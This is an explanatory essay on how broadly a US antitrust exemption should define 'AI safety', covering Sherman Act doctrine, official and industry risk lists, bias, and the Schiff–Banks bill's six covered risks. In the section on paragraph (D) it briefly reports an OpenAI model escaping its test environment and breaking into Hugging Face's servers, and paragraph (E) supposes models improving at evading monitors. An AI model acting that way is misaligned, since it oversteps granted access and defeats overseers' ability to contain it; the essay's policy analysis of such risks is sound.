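# How broadly a statute should define "AI safety" for antitrust protection

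## What an antitrust exemption does and why its definition of safety matters

US antitrust law forbids companies from agreeing on matters that competition should decide. An antitrust exemption is a statutory rule that specified conduct does not violate that law. Congress has passed exemptions for insurers, for organised labour and, in 2015, for companies that share information about cyberattacks. Whether to pass another became a pressing question in September 2026, when the heads of several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, called for slower and more coordinated AI development. The Schiff–Banks bill, already before Congress, would exempt some cooperation of this kind.

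Such a statute has to name the dangers it covers. Congress could cover only catastrophes, such as a biological weapon built with a model's help, or it could also include foreign espionage, images of child abuse, hateful speech, or hiring software that disfavours women. This choice will affect what companies' lawyers allow them to discuss with rivals. How much it matters depends on the law that applies without an exemption.

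### The ordinary law on agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the principal US antitrust statute, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court has long read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. Courts decide what is unreasonable in two ways, which the law firm Holland & Knight describes in an analysis of agreements to slow AI development.

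Some agreements between competitors are illegal per se, meaning automatically. These include agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide markets or limit output. Once a plaintiff proves such an agreement, the court does not consider its effect on the market or the firms' reasons for making it. Courts apply the rule of reason to most other agreements, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. Joint research normally falls under the rule of reason.

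The legal risk of an agreement depends heavily on its form, as one proposal for a pause shows. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model failed would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models until someone found a fix. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) grades versions of this scheme by legal risk. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and Section 1 hardly applies. If each signs a separate contract with a common auditor who can order a pause, the arrangement is easier to defend, though one firm's failed test still holds back another firm's product. A formal pact to stop is an agreement to limit output, and a court might condemn it per se. The terms that would make a pause work (firm commitments, notification,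 verification, penalties for cheating) also prove that an agreement exists.

A safety agreement can also be a group boycott, in which firms agree not to deal with a target, or to deal only on set terms. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington who defended poor clients had refused new appointments until the city paid them more, and the Supreme Court held the boycott illegal per se. Courts weigh other boycotts under the rule of reason, particularly where the firms have a plausible business reason for common rules. AI developers could face a boycott claim if they agreed to cut off a customer whose uses they thought unsafe, or to buy computing power only from suppliers who enforced their standard. Shared rules about content carry the same risk, and the social network X sued advertisers in the alliance known as GARM over theirs.

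The Justice Department can bring these cases under the Sherman Act, as criminal or civil proceedings, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can challenge the same conduct under its own statute. State attorneys general have independent authority, as The National Law Review's *DOJ Antitrust Division Defers to State Attorneys General* notes in a discussion of mergers. For example, when the Justice Department declined to challenge Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, a group of states sued and won conditions in a settlement, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

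Private firms and consumers can sue too, and a successful plaintiff recovers three times the loss (treble damages). On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action in California against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. The subscribers claim that the four companies agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

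The suit may well fail. Public statements of support for a rival's essay are weak evidence of an agreement, and private plaintiffs must also show antitrust injury, meaning harm that results from reduced competition. Such harm is hard to prove when it consists of products that never appeared. In a recent case over Google's search agreements, which The Legal 500 also describes, a federal judge dismissed consumers' claims about lost innovation because they had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed. But a defendant that wins still pays for its defence, and a company's lawyers consider that cost when they advise it.

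### Why safety is not a defence by itself

A developer accused under Section 1 would naturally argue that the agreement made its product safer. The Supreme Court considered a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade members to bid against each other on price. According to MTSU's summary of the case, an engineer could not quote a price until a client had hired him. The federal government sued, and the society argued that price competition would produce inferior engineering and endanger the public. According to Justia's summary, the trial court held that the rule violated Section 1 on its face and saw no need for findings about whether the danger was real.

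The Supreme Court agreed, calling the society's argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". As Felstead explains the reasoning, Congress had already judged that competition produces better results, so a court may not consider the argument that competition is too dangerous for one particular industry. The rule of reason is therefore narrower than its name suggests, because it lets a judge weigh effects on competition against each other but not against some other public good.

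This leaves room for a good deal of safety work. Two developers that test each other's models can argue that joint testing gives buyers a more reliable product or brings it to market sooner, and a court may count both as benefits to competition. They cannot safely argue that the public needs protection from the race itself, which is the argument for a coordinated slowdown. The subscribers' complaint relies on this limit. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their claim that competitors may not decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous.

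A court might treat a monitored pause more leniently than the engineers' ban on bidding, because the worst harms from AI would fall on people who never bought anything from a developer. Felstead raises this possibility but points out that a company would need to spend years in litigation to find out.

### What an exemption changes

Conduct covered by an antitrust exemption does not violate antitrust law. For example, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 provides that the sharing of certain threat information between companies "shall not be considered a violation of any provision of antitrust laws". A company whose sharing is covered does not have to show that it benefits competition, and neither a federal agency nor a private plaintiff has a federal antitrust claim against the company for it.

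Some protections are weaker than an exemption. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that qualifying joint research is judged under the rule of reason, and it can limit a plaintiff to actual rather than treble damages. But Felstead (2026) observes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it does not protect an agreement to pause. Agency guidance is weaker still. It describes how federal enforcers intend to use their discretion, and a judge in a private suit may find it persuasive or ignore it.

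Because an exemption is so strong, courts read it narrowly. In *Group Life & Health Insurance Co. v. Royal Drug Co.* (1979), a Texas insurer had agreed with pharmacies on the price of prescription drugs and relied on an exemption for "the business of insurance". The Supreme Court held that these agreements were not the business of insurance, even though the insurer had made them to serve its policyholders. Competition is the general rule in the economy, and judges assume that Congress gave up no more of it than the text requires.

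Firms therefore cannot count on a generous interpretation to fill gaps in a statute on AI safety. If the list of covered risks (the dangers that the statute names) includes biological weapons but omits fraud, an exchange of warnings about fraud is outside the exemption. The exchange is not automatically illegal, but it gets ordinary antitrust review. It would probably pass the rule of reason, since a warning about a new scam technique limits nobody's prices or output. An agreement to delay every model that can write a convincing scam email would get the same review and might not survive it. A gap in the list therefore matters much more when companies agree to restrict what they sell than when they share technical information.

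### The dispute over whether an exemption is needed

This difference between sharing and restricting also explains much of the argument in September 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging developers to slow down together. He wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that his company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to do so, according to NDTV Profit. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes a statement in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said the work could begin without an exemption. Lehane was defending talks already under way, while Amodei's plan went further and called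 for common limits on development, so the two positions are easier to reconcile than the headlines suggested.

Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the FTC, said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption are asking for barriers against challengers. "That sure sounds like moat digging," he added. The Indian Express reported that he was giving a personal opinion. It also quoted Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, a smaller Canadian competitor, who shared Ferguson's worry and objected to rules written by a few aligned companies "behind an antitrust waiver".

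Other current and former officials held that existing law was enough, in remarks collected by Mondaq, a site that carries commentary by law firms. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a concrete concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said that existing laws deal with dangerous and defective products. Her point is slightly different, because a law against defective products does not determine whether two rivals may meet to discuss one.

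The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found similar views in a larger sample. It asked a panel of unnamed antitrust experts about a coordinated slowdown. Almost none wanted Congress to write a special exemption, though most would have welcomed guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another feared that Congress would enact rules that the technology soon outgrew. Because the panel is small and anonymous, it shows only the general direction of specialist opinion.

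The best reply comes from Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, though its writers advised the sponsors of the Schiff–Banks bill and are not neutral. It concedes that current law probably permits some sharing of information about AI risks. But it argues that a statement of federal enforcement policy would not protect companies from private plaintiffs or state-law claims, and that in-house lawyers who are unsure will tell engineers not to call their counterparts at other companies. The evidence that lawyers discourage these calls comes mostly from developers and their employees, often off the record, and they have a stake in the question. The history of cybersecurity offers firmer support. Federal agencies declared in 2014 that antitrust was no obstacle to sharing threat information, but Congress still thought a statute necessary the following year.

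New guidance could narrow the disagreement, but it has been slow. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. They opened a public inquiry into a replacement in the first half of 2026 and were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In September, Woodward indicated that his department was considering guidance specific to AI safety. The experts on the Chamber's panel were still asking for guidance in mid-November, and the agencies do not appear to have issued any by then.

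### Five candidate scopes

If Congress writes an exemption, it can choose among five scopes of covered risks. Each scope includes everything in the one before it.

1. **Catastrophe only.** The list covers dangers of mass casualties or very large damage. The usual examples are weapons uplift, where a model makes a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon easier to build or use, and loss of control, where the people responsible for a system can no longer oversee, restrict or stop it.
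2. **Plus national security.** The list adds harms to the state that need not kill anyone, such as a foreign government's theft of a model or the copying of its abilities by a foreign rival.
3. **Plus illegal content.** The list adds material that the law already forbids, above all images of child sexual abuse.
4. **Plus lawful but harmful content.** The list adds speech and images that people may legally publish but that many companies would rather not produce or host, for instance hateful speech, graphic violence and a good many political deepfakes.
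5. **Plus bias and other everyday harms.** The list adds discrimination in hiring or lending, invasions of privacy, bad advice and the other ways in which an AI product can injure an ordinary user.

Legislators have already decided what counts as child abuse material, so companies that act together against it are applying a legal definition. With lawful content, the companies must decide for themselves what to restrict. They engage in content coordination when they agree with rivals on which lawful speech, images or model outputs to refuse, remove or not fund. Bias raises a related difficulty. Almost every choice about how a model behaves affects how it treats different people, so a list that includes bias could cover most of the product.

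If a legislator makes the list too narrow, useful cooperation remains exposed to lawsuits, and cautious lawyers may discourage it. The loss is largest for joint restrictions on output, which ordinary antitrust law treats most harshly, and smallest for technical warnings. A list that is too broad shelters collusion or censorship. If the few companies that supply most of the leading models could lawfully agree on which opinions their models will not express, a dissatisfied user would have no rival to turn to and the usual antitrust remedy would be unavailable. The engineers in the 1978 case show how easily an exemption could shelter collusion. They said that their ban on competitive bids protected the public, and an exemption for undefined "public safety" would have given them a respectable argument that the ban was legal.

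## How governments and industry bodies have defined AI safety

"AI safety" would be hardly more precise in an exemption than the engineers' "public safety". Judges normally give an undefined phrase in a statute the ordinary meaning it had when the legislature passed the statute, and official documents of the time are natural evidence of that meaning. Those documents disagree about what "AI safety" means, and governments have changed their minds about it more than once since 2023.

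### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration about how they would develop AI. Eight more joined in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The original text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), contains eight commitments under the headings of safety, security and trust.

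Under the first heading, the companies promised to red-team their models, which means having testers try to make a model do something harmful. The testers were to give particular attention to five subjects: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; the use of tools and control of physical systems; a model's ability to copy itself; and "societal risks, such as bias and discrimination". But most of the companies' promises about bias, privacy and the protection of children came under the third heading, trust. Lawyers could therefore cite the document on either side of a dispute over whether bias is a safety matter.

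In one commitment, the companies agreed to work toward sharing information with one another on "trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to circumvent safeguards". Technology firms usually call their content moderation department "trust and safety", so this promise extended well beyond weapons. It gave the companies no antitrust protection, because a promise to the White House does not change the Sherman Act, but it does show what the government and the leading developers thought they might usefully discuss in 2023.

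### The renamed institutes in Britain and the United States

The British government set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would study "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the same announcement Kyle said the institute's work "won't change".

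Kyle (2025) explained the division of labour ten days later in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that bias still mattered, but that his department was dealing with it through other programmes, such as a competition for technical remedies to discrimination. The institute would still work on loss of control, and he warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

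The resulting list is hard to place on a scale from narrow to broad because it includes fraud, an everyday crime that rarely causes a catastrophe, but leaves out discrimination, which can also be illegal. The AI Security Institute's own account of its research is broader still. It lists cyber misuse, alignment (whether models behave as intended), control, and "human influence", the study of how AI could sway people's views and reduce their autonomy. An agreement among companies to restrict persuasive outputs would raise questions of bias or free speech, even though research on persuasion need not.

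In July 2026 the government moved the institute from the technology department to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Its official mission is now to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI" and to develop and test mitigations, but the mission statement does not name any specific risks. In October ministers promised the institute another £120 million, citing "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats", according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

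The American change was more overtly political. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems, compare American and foreign models, and defend American companies against burdensome regulation abroad.

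Lutnick did not list what he was dropping. His statement mentions neither bias nor loss of control, but the words "such as" leave room for risks it does not name. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the change "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". This is partly right, since the centre went on testing models for weapons and cyber risks, but its priorities had moved a long way from the 2023 commitments. In March, NIST (2026), the federal standards agency that houses the centre, presented the centre's work under five focus areas: the adoption of AI in the American economy, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and the protection of American AI from adversaries.

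The new priorities also affected the centre's agreements with developers. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says officials renegotiated earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan.

By November 2026 the centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that the centre had no permanent leader and that officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. On the centre's current page, NIST uses "SI standards" in a sentence that had "AI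 standards" the year before. The centre's recent output still includes guidance on incidents during model training and evaluation, so its practical work goes beyond the three examples that Lutnick gave.

These changes count against exempting cooperation on whatever risks the government's AI centre studies. An administration could then widen or narrow an antitrust exemption just by announcing a change in the centre's work. Congress could fix the centre's duties in law first. *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to establish the centre in statute. But an agency's duties are a poor guide to what rivals should be free to agree on. CAISI's functions include tracking competition with China and helping American AI to spread, and neither is a danger that companies need to cooperate against.

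### The EU's four systemic risks

The European Union has a more structured list. Its AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties where a model poses "systemic risk". In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to comply. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk (European Commission, 2025).

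Under this chapter, a provider must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. The two sets of risks come from separate parts of an appendix. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes a short list of risks that need particular attention and a longer catalogue of risk types, with examples ranging from major accidents to harm to democratic processes. Freedom from discrimination is a fundamental right in EU law, so bias can fall under the longer catalogue if its effects are large enough.

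Three of the four specified risks would fit easily in a statute limited to catastrophes, but harmful manipulation is harder to place. The code defines it roughly as strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers with persuasion, deception or personalised messages. A model could cause a catastrophe by giving military officers a false belief that an attack was coming, but writing thousands of tailored, truthful messages for a political party is something campaigns already pay people to do. In many cases between these two, the only evidence of manipulation is that the message worked.

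A provider that follows the EU code decides what counts as manipulation for its own model, and a regulator can question that decision. If the provider interprets the term too broadly, the result is mostly some unnecessary testing. Under an antitrust exemption, the same interpretation would let several rivals decide together which kinds of persuasion their models will refuse to produce. A legislator who copies the European list would need to notice this difference, because a broad list does much less harm when it defines what companies should examine than when it defines what they may agree on.

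### Two industry lists

Industry bodies have written their own definitions, and two of them differ widely. The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit through which frontier developers cooperate. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, days after they promised the White House to establish or join such a forum, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its remit is much narrower than that promise. It covers significant risks to public safety and national security, above all from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and from advanced cyberattacks, but not bias or hateful speech.

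In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Threats include attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society. Only this last category depends on how serious the harm is. A jailbreak is a vulnerability whether the user wants help making a nerve agent or writing a pornographic story, so any restriction to grave risks has to come from the Forum's general remit. Members have also used the Forum to share information about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Distillation threatens the members' revenue as well as national security.

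MLCommons has a far longer list. It is a consortium of companies and academics, best known for benchmarks that measure the speed of AI hardware. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, a test of how chatbots respond to dangerous or improper requests. The testers send a chatbot a large number of prompts, count the unacceptable answers and give the system a grade. The prompts cover twelve kinds of hazard:

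- physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons
- non-physical hazards: non-violent crimes, intellectual property violations, defamation, hate, and invasions of privacy
- hazards that depend on the context: sexual content, and specialised advice on elections, finance, health or law

This list does little harm to competition as a guide to testing. A developer with a bad grade for legal advice can improve its chatbot or ignore the grade, and customers can judge for themselves. But if a statute used the list to define the risks it covers, rival developers could agree that none of their chatbots would answer legal or medical questions, and claim an exemption for the agreement. Their customers would lose a cheap source of help, and lawyers and doctors would face less competition. Although long, the list omits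 loss of control, because AILuminate tests a chatbot's answers to users and not what an autonomous system might do on its own.

| List | Weapons and cyberattacks | Loss of control | Speech and persuasion | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Included | Self-replication only | "Trust and safety risks" | Included |
| UK institute (since 2025) | Included | Included | Research on human influence | Excluded by name |
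| US centre (2025 statement) | Included | Not named | Foreign influence through adversaries' systems | Not named |
| EU code (2025) | Included | Included | Harmful manipulation | Only through fundamental rights |
| Frontier Model Forum | Included | Only as a capability of concern | Outside the remit | Outside the remit |
| AILuminate (2024) | Included | Absent | Hate, sexual content, some advice | Only as hateful output |

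Only weapons and cyberattacks appear on all six lists. A judge applying the term "AI safety" without a statutory definition could safely include those two but would have to choose among the sources for everything else. Because courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly, a company could not count on the exemption covering any risk that some lists omit, even one as central as loss of control.

### Whether a statute could adopt an industry list

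Congress might avoid drafting a list by adopting one of these by reference, for instance by exempting cooperation "within the remit of the Frontier Model Forum". The engineers who wrote the list could then keep it current, but they would also benefit from the exemption.

Such a list can change quickly. The April 2024 trial version of MLCommons's benchmark had thirteen hazard categories, including one for elections. Eight months later there were twelve, and elections came under specialised advice. The change was made in good faith and hardly matters for a benchmark. But if the list had set the limits of an antitrust exemption, the working group's revision would have changed federal law.

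An older case shows how companies with a motive can try to control a private standard. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes an electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law. In the early 1980s, a manufacturer proposed that the code permit plastic conduit, tubing that carries electrical wires through a building. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting, where it failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the steel interests were not immune from antitrust liability. Makers of plastic conduit could turn to the antitrust laws, but competitors injured by a rewritten list of AI risks might not be able to, because the list itself would determine whether those laws applied.

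The exemption may also be unconstitutional. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. An exemption differs in one respect, because it does not order outsiders to do anything, but it does take away their right to sue through a list they had no vote on.

Congress could reduce these problems by adopting a list as it stood on a particular date. Federal agencies do this when they incorporate private standards into regulations, which cover only the approved edition. A fixed list prevents an industry body's members from widening their own exemption, but Congress would have to act again whenever a new danger appeared. That removes the main reason for relying on an industry body, so legislators might as well write the list themselves.

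### Whether bias belongs in the definition

These lists disagree most sharply over whether to include bias. Many researchers and civil rights groups object to its exclusion, and they have strong evidence that biased systems injure people. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examines software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software used a patient's predicted cost as a measure of illness. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the software underestimated Black patients' needs. The researchers calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Engineers in other industries would call this a safety failure, because an unintended design error caused sick people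 to miss care.

The harm is also already happening, whereas an engineered pandemic remains a forecast. When the British institute dropped bias, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected for a different reason. It saw the British institute's partnership with defence scientists as a turn towards military uses of AI, and warned that frontier models carry their own security risks in those uses. On this view, a definition limited to security is no more neutral than a broad one, because it favours the dangers that worry governments over those that fall on people with little power.

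There is also an argument for joint action on bias, though civil rights groups rarely put it in antitrust terms. Developers train on similar data, so their models may reproduce the same prejudices. A developer that finds a hidden pattern of discrimination could spare the others and their users much harm by describing it. A developer that tests carefully on its own also bears a cost that less scrupulous rivals avoid. A statute that omits bias may also keep a developer's fairness team out of meetings that its biosecurity team can attend.

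The difficulty begins when companies go beyond sharing tests and agree on a standard of fairness, because there are several reasonable standards and a system often cannot meet them all. Suppose a bank's software assesses 100 loan applicants from each of two groups. In the first group 50 would default, and in the second 20 would. The software refuses 50 people in the first group, of whom 40 would have defaulted, and 20 in the second, of whom 16 would have. It treats the groups alike by two measures, since in each group 80% of the people it refuses would have defaulted, and it refuses 80% of those who would have defaulted. But it wrongly refuses 20% of the reliable applicants in the first group (10 of 50) and only 5% in the second (4 of 80).

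The bank can equalise these wrongful refusals only by giving up equality on another measure. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, 2016) and *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (Alexandra Chouldechova, 2017) prove more generally that some plausible standards of fairness conflict when the underlying rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect. A developer has to decide which unfairness to tolerate, and cannot settle that question by collecting more data.

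Chatbots raise the same problem in a less quantitative form. People disagree about whether a model should describe a group as the average person does or as its members would prefer. Governments disagree too, as the current administration's campaign against "woke AI" shows. If the leading developers agreed on a standard, a bank or hospital could no longer buy the product that best fits its own duties, and any flaw in the standard would affect every product at once. Companies can also advertise fairness, and customers can test it. This is less true of safeguards against biological weapons, which mostly benefit people who never use the product.

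Discrimination in hiring and lending is already illegal in the United States, so no company needs a rival's consent to avoid it. Civil rights groups generally haven't asked for companies to have more freedom, either. In response to the White House commitments in 2023, Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that voluntary promises were "not enough when it comes to Big Tech" and called for enforceable rules on fairness, privacy and civil rights, Common Dreams reported. The evidence of harm supports requiring a regulator to police bias much more directly than it supports letting developers make agreements about bias with their competitors.

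The case for including bias is therefore strongest for exchanges of test data, methods and discovered faults. Most of these exchanges, like warnings about fraud, would probably survive ordinary antitrust review without an exemption. An exemption would make more difference to an agreement on how models should treat different groups, but the objections to including bias are also strongest for that kind of agreement.

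## The Schiff–Banks bill and the six risks it covers

The Schiff–Banks bill covers six AI risks, and bias is not one of them. Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, alongside a House version from Representatives Bob Latta of Ohio and George Whitesides of California. The Senate text, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, exempts cooperation against a "covered artificial intelligence security risk" and never uses the phrase "AI safety". It defines a covered risk as the potential for AI to do one or more of six things.

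The exemption applies to two kinds of conduct. Subsection (a)(1) allows companies to exchange information or assistance (including software, data and staff) about a covered risk. Subsection (a)(2) allows them to agree to delay or limit the release, development, training or use of AI in order to reduce a covered risk. The 2015 cybersecurity act is a precedent for exchanging information but not for agreeing to delay. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* similarly describes the 2014 federal guidance as a useful model for technical warnings that does not resolve questions about the pace of development or the timing of releases.

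The exemption is not limited to frontier developers or their models, although the bill's long title mentions "frontier model risks". Any two companies can use it, and its definition of artificial intelligence, taken from an earlier defence statute, is wide enough to include most machine learning. The six paragraphs on covered risks are therefore the main limit on its subject matter.

### The six covered risks

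Paragraph (A) deals with China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, which the bill calls covered nations. It applies where one of them, or an entity it owns, controls or directs, might steal, distil, weaponise, train, develop or deploy AI in a way that significantly threatens national security. Two American developers could compare lists of fake accounts through which a Chinese military laboratory was copying their models, but the paragraph would not cover the same copying by a French start-up. It is harder to apply to a private Chinese company such as Moonshot AI, which Just Security reports was accused by a White House official of distilling an Anthropic model. American developers would need evidence that the Chinese state controls or directs such a company, and they may have no way to get it.

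Paragraph (B) covers the risk that AI would "substantially facilitate" making or using a listed weapon. Developers could exchange test results showing that a model helps an amateur grow a dangerous virus. An agreement about instructions for pipe bombs or home-made rifles would not be covered, because conventional weapons are not listed. The bill does not define "offensive cyber weapon", so the term's scope is open to argument. A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and the engineers who fix them. If several developers agreed to sell such a model only to chosen customers, a court would have to decide how much help to an attacker counts as substantial. "Substantially" refers to the model's contribution, not the resulting harm, so the paragraph sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

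Paragraph (C) covers disruption of critical infrastructure, or loss of operational control over it, if the likely result is a significant impact on "security, national public health or safety". A power company and an AI developer could share evidence that an AI agent can open the circuit breakers on an electricity grid. They could not claim protection for an agreement about a shopping assistant that orders the wrong goods. Software like the hospital system in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues, which underestimated the needs of Black patients, falls between these examples. A lawyer could call this a "degradation" of the health system with a significant impact on public health. The argument would probably fail, since courts read exemptions narrowly and the paragraph is mostly about systems that break down, but a company that wanted to bring bias within the bill would probably start with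 paragraph (C).

The fourth risk, in paragraph (D), is that AI will substantially reduce somebody's ability to oversee, evaluate, contain, disable or terminate it. The paragraph describes loss of control without using the term. Developers could compare logs from an agent that escaped its test environment, as an OpenAI model did when it broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The paragraph does not cover bad legal advice from a chatbot that its developer can correct at any time. The loss of control need not cause any injury, and the list of people who might lose control includes ordinary users.

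This breadth matters for open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical parameters so that anyone can download and run them. After publication, the developer can no longer disable the model or restrict access to it. Companies that sell closed models might therefore agree never to publish their weights, which would remove a possible source of cheap competition, and claim protection under paragraph (D). The bill may not protect such an agreement, because it covers only control by people with "authority or responsibility" over the system. A developer that gives its model away has arguably given up both, though a court could decide either way.

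Paragraph (E) adds AI that improves itself, or substantially helps other AI to do so, but only if this creates a substantial risk of something listed in paragraphs (A) to (D). If successive versions of a model were redesigning their own training and getting better at evading monitors, developers could agree to stop that line of work. An agreement to limit coding assistants because they put programmers out of work would not qualify. The bill does not specify how much human direction prevents an improvement from being "autonomous", so it is less clear whether paragraph (E) applies when a model writes most of the code for its successor but engineers choose the goals and approve the changes. AI research may work this way for years.

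The last paragraph, (F), covers vulnerability to unauthorised access, if the access creates a substantial risk of any of the other five dangers or benefits a covered nation. Developers could warn each other about Russian intelligence officers trying to copy a model's weights, but could not act together against families who share one paid account. The bill counts systematic querying to copy a model's abilities as unauthorised access, so the paragraph might also cover copying by an American rival. Suppose a start-up in Texas distils a leading model and publishes the result, which a Chinese laboratory could then download. The leading developers might argue that the start-up had created a risk under paragraph (A). If courts accepted such a remote connection, the bill would protect joint action against almost any domestic copying. Developers also have some influence over the paragraph's scope,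 because they write the terms of service that determine which uses are authorised.

### What the list omits

The bill does not mention bias, deception in elections, fraud, child safety, self-harm or content moderation. Companies that compared ways to stop chatbots from encouraging suicidal teenagers would remain subject to ordinary antitrust law. The bill is closest to the second of the five candidate scopes, catastrophe plus national security, although several of its paragraphs apply to harms well short of a catastrophe.

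Some subjects the bill omits overlap with ones it lists. The Department of Homeland Security classed voting systems as critical infrastructure in 2017, so paragraph (C) could protect cooperation to prevent an AI attack on a voter registration database. The bill would not protect cooperation over what voters see during the campaign, such as a fake video of a candidate, because such content does not interfere with a voting system.

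The word "security" will help judges a little with doubtful cases, since it suggests attacks and breakdowns more than unfairness or bad taste. It could not replace the six paragraphs, because it can also be read broadly. When the British government renamed its AI institute, it counted fraud and child sexual abuse as security issues.

### What "exclusive purpose" requires

Conduct qualifies only if it has the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. The bill defines this phrase more loosely than ordinary English does, allowing other purposes for "not more than an insubstantial part of the relevant action", but it gives no percentage.

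Courts have long interpreted similar language in tax law. In *Better Business Bureau v. United States* (1945), an organisation that taught the public about fraud sought exemption from a payroll tax as an exclusively educational body. The Supreme Court refused because the organisation also served the commercial interests of business. It held that a single substantial non-educational purpose defeats the exemption, however many educational purposes the organisation has. A judge who applied this reasoning to the Schiff–Banks bill would reject a pact that reduced a biological risk if the companies also adopted it to protect their prices.

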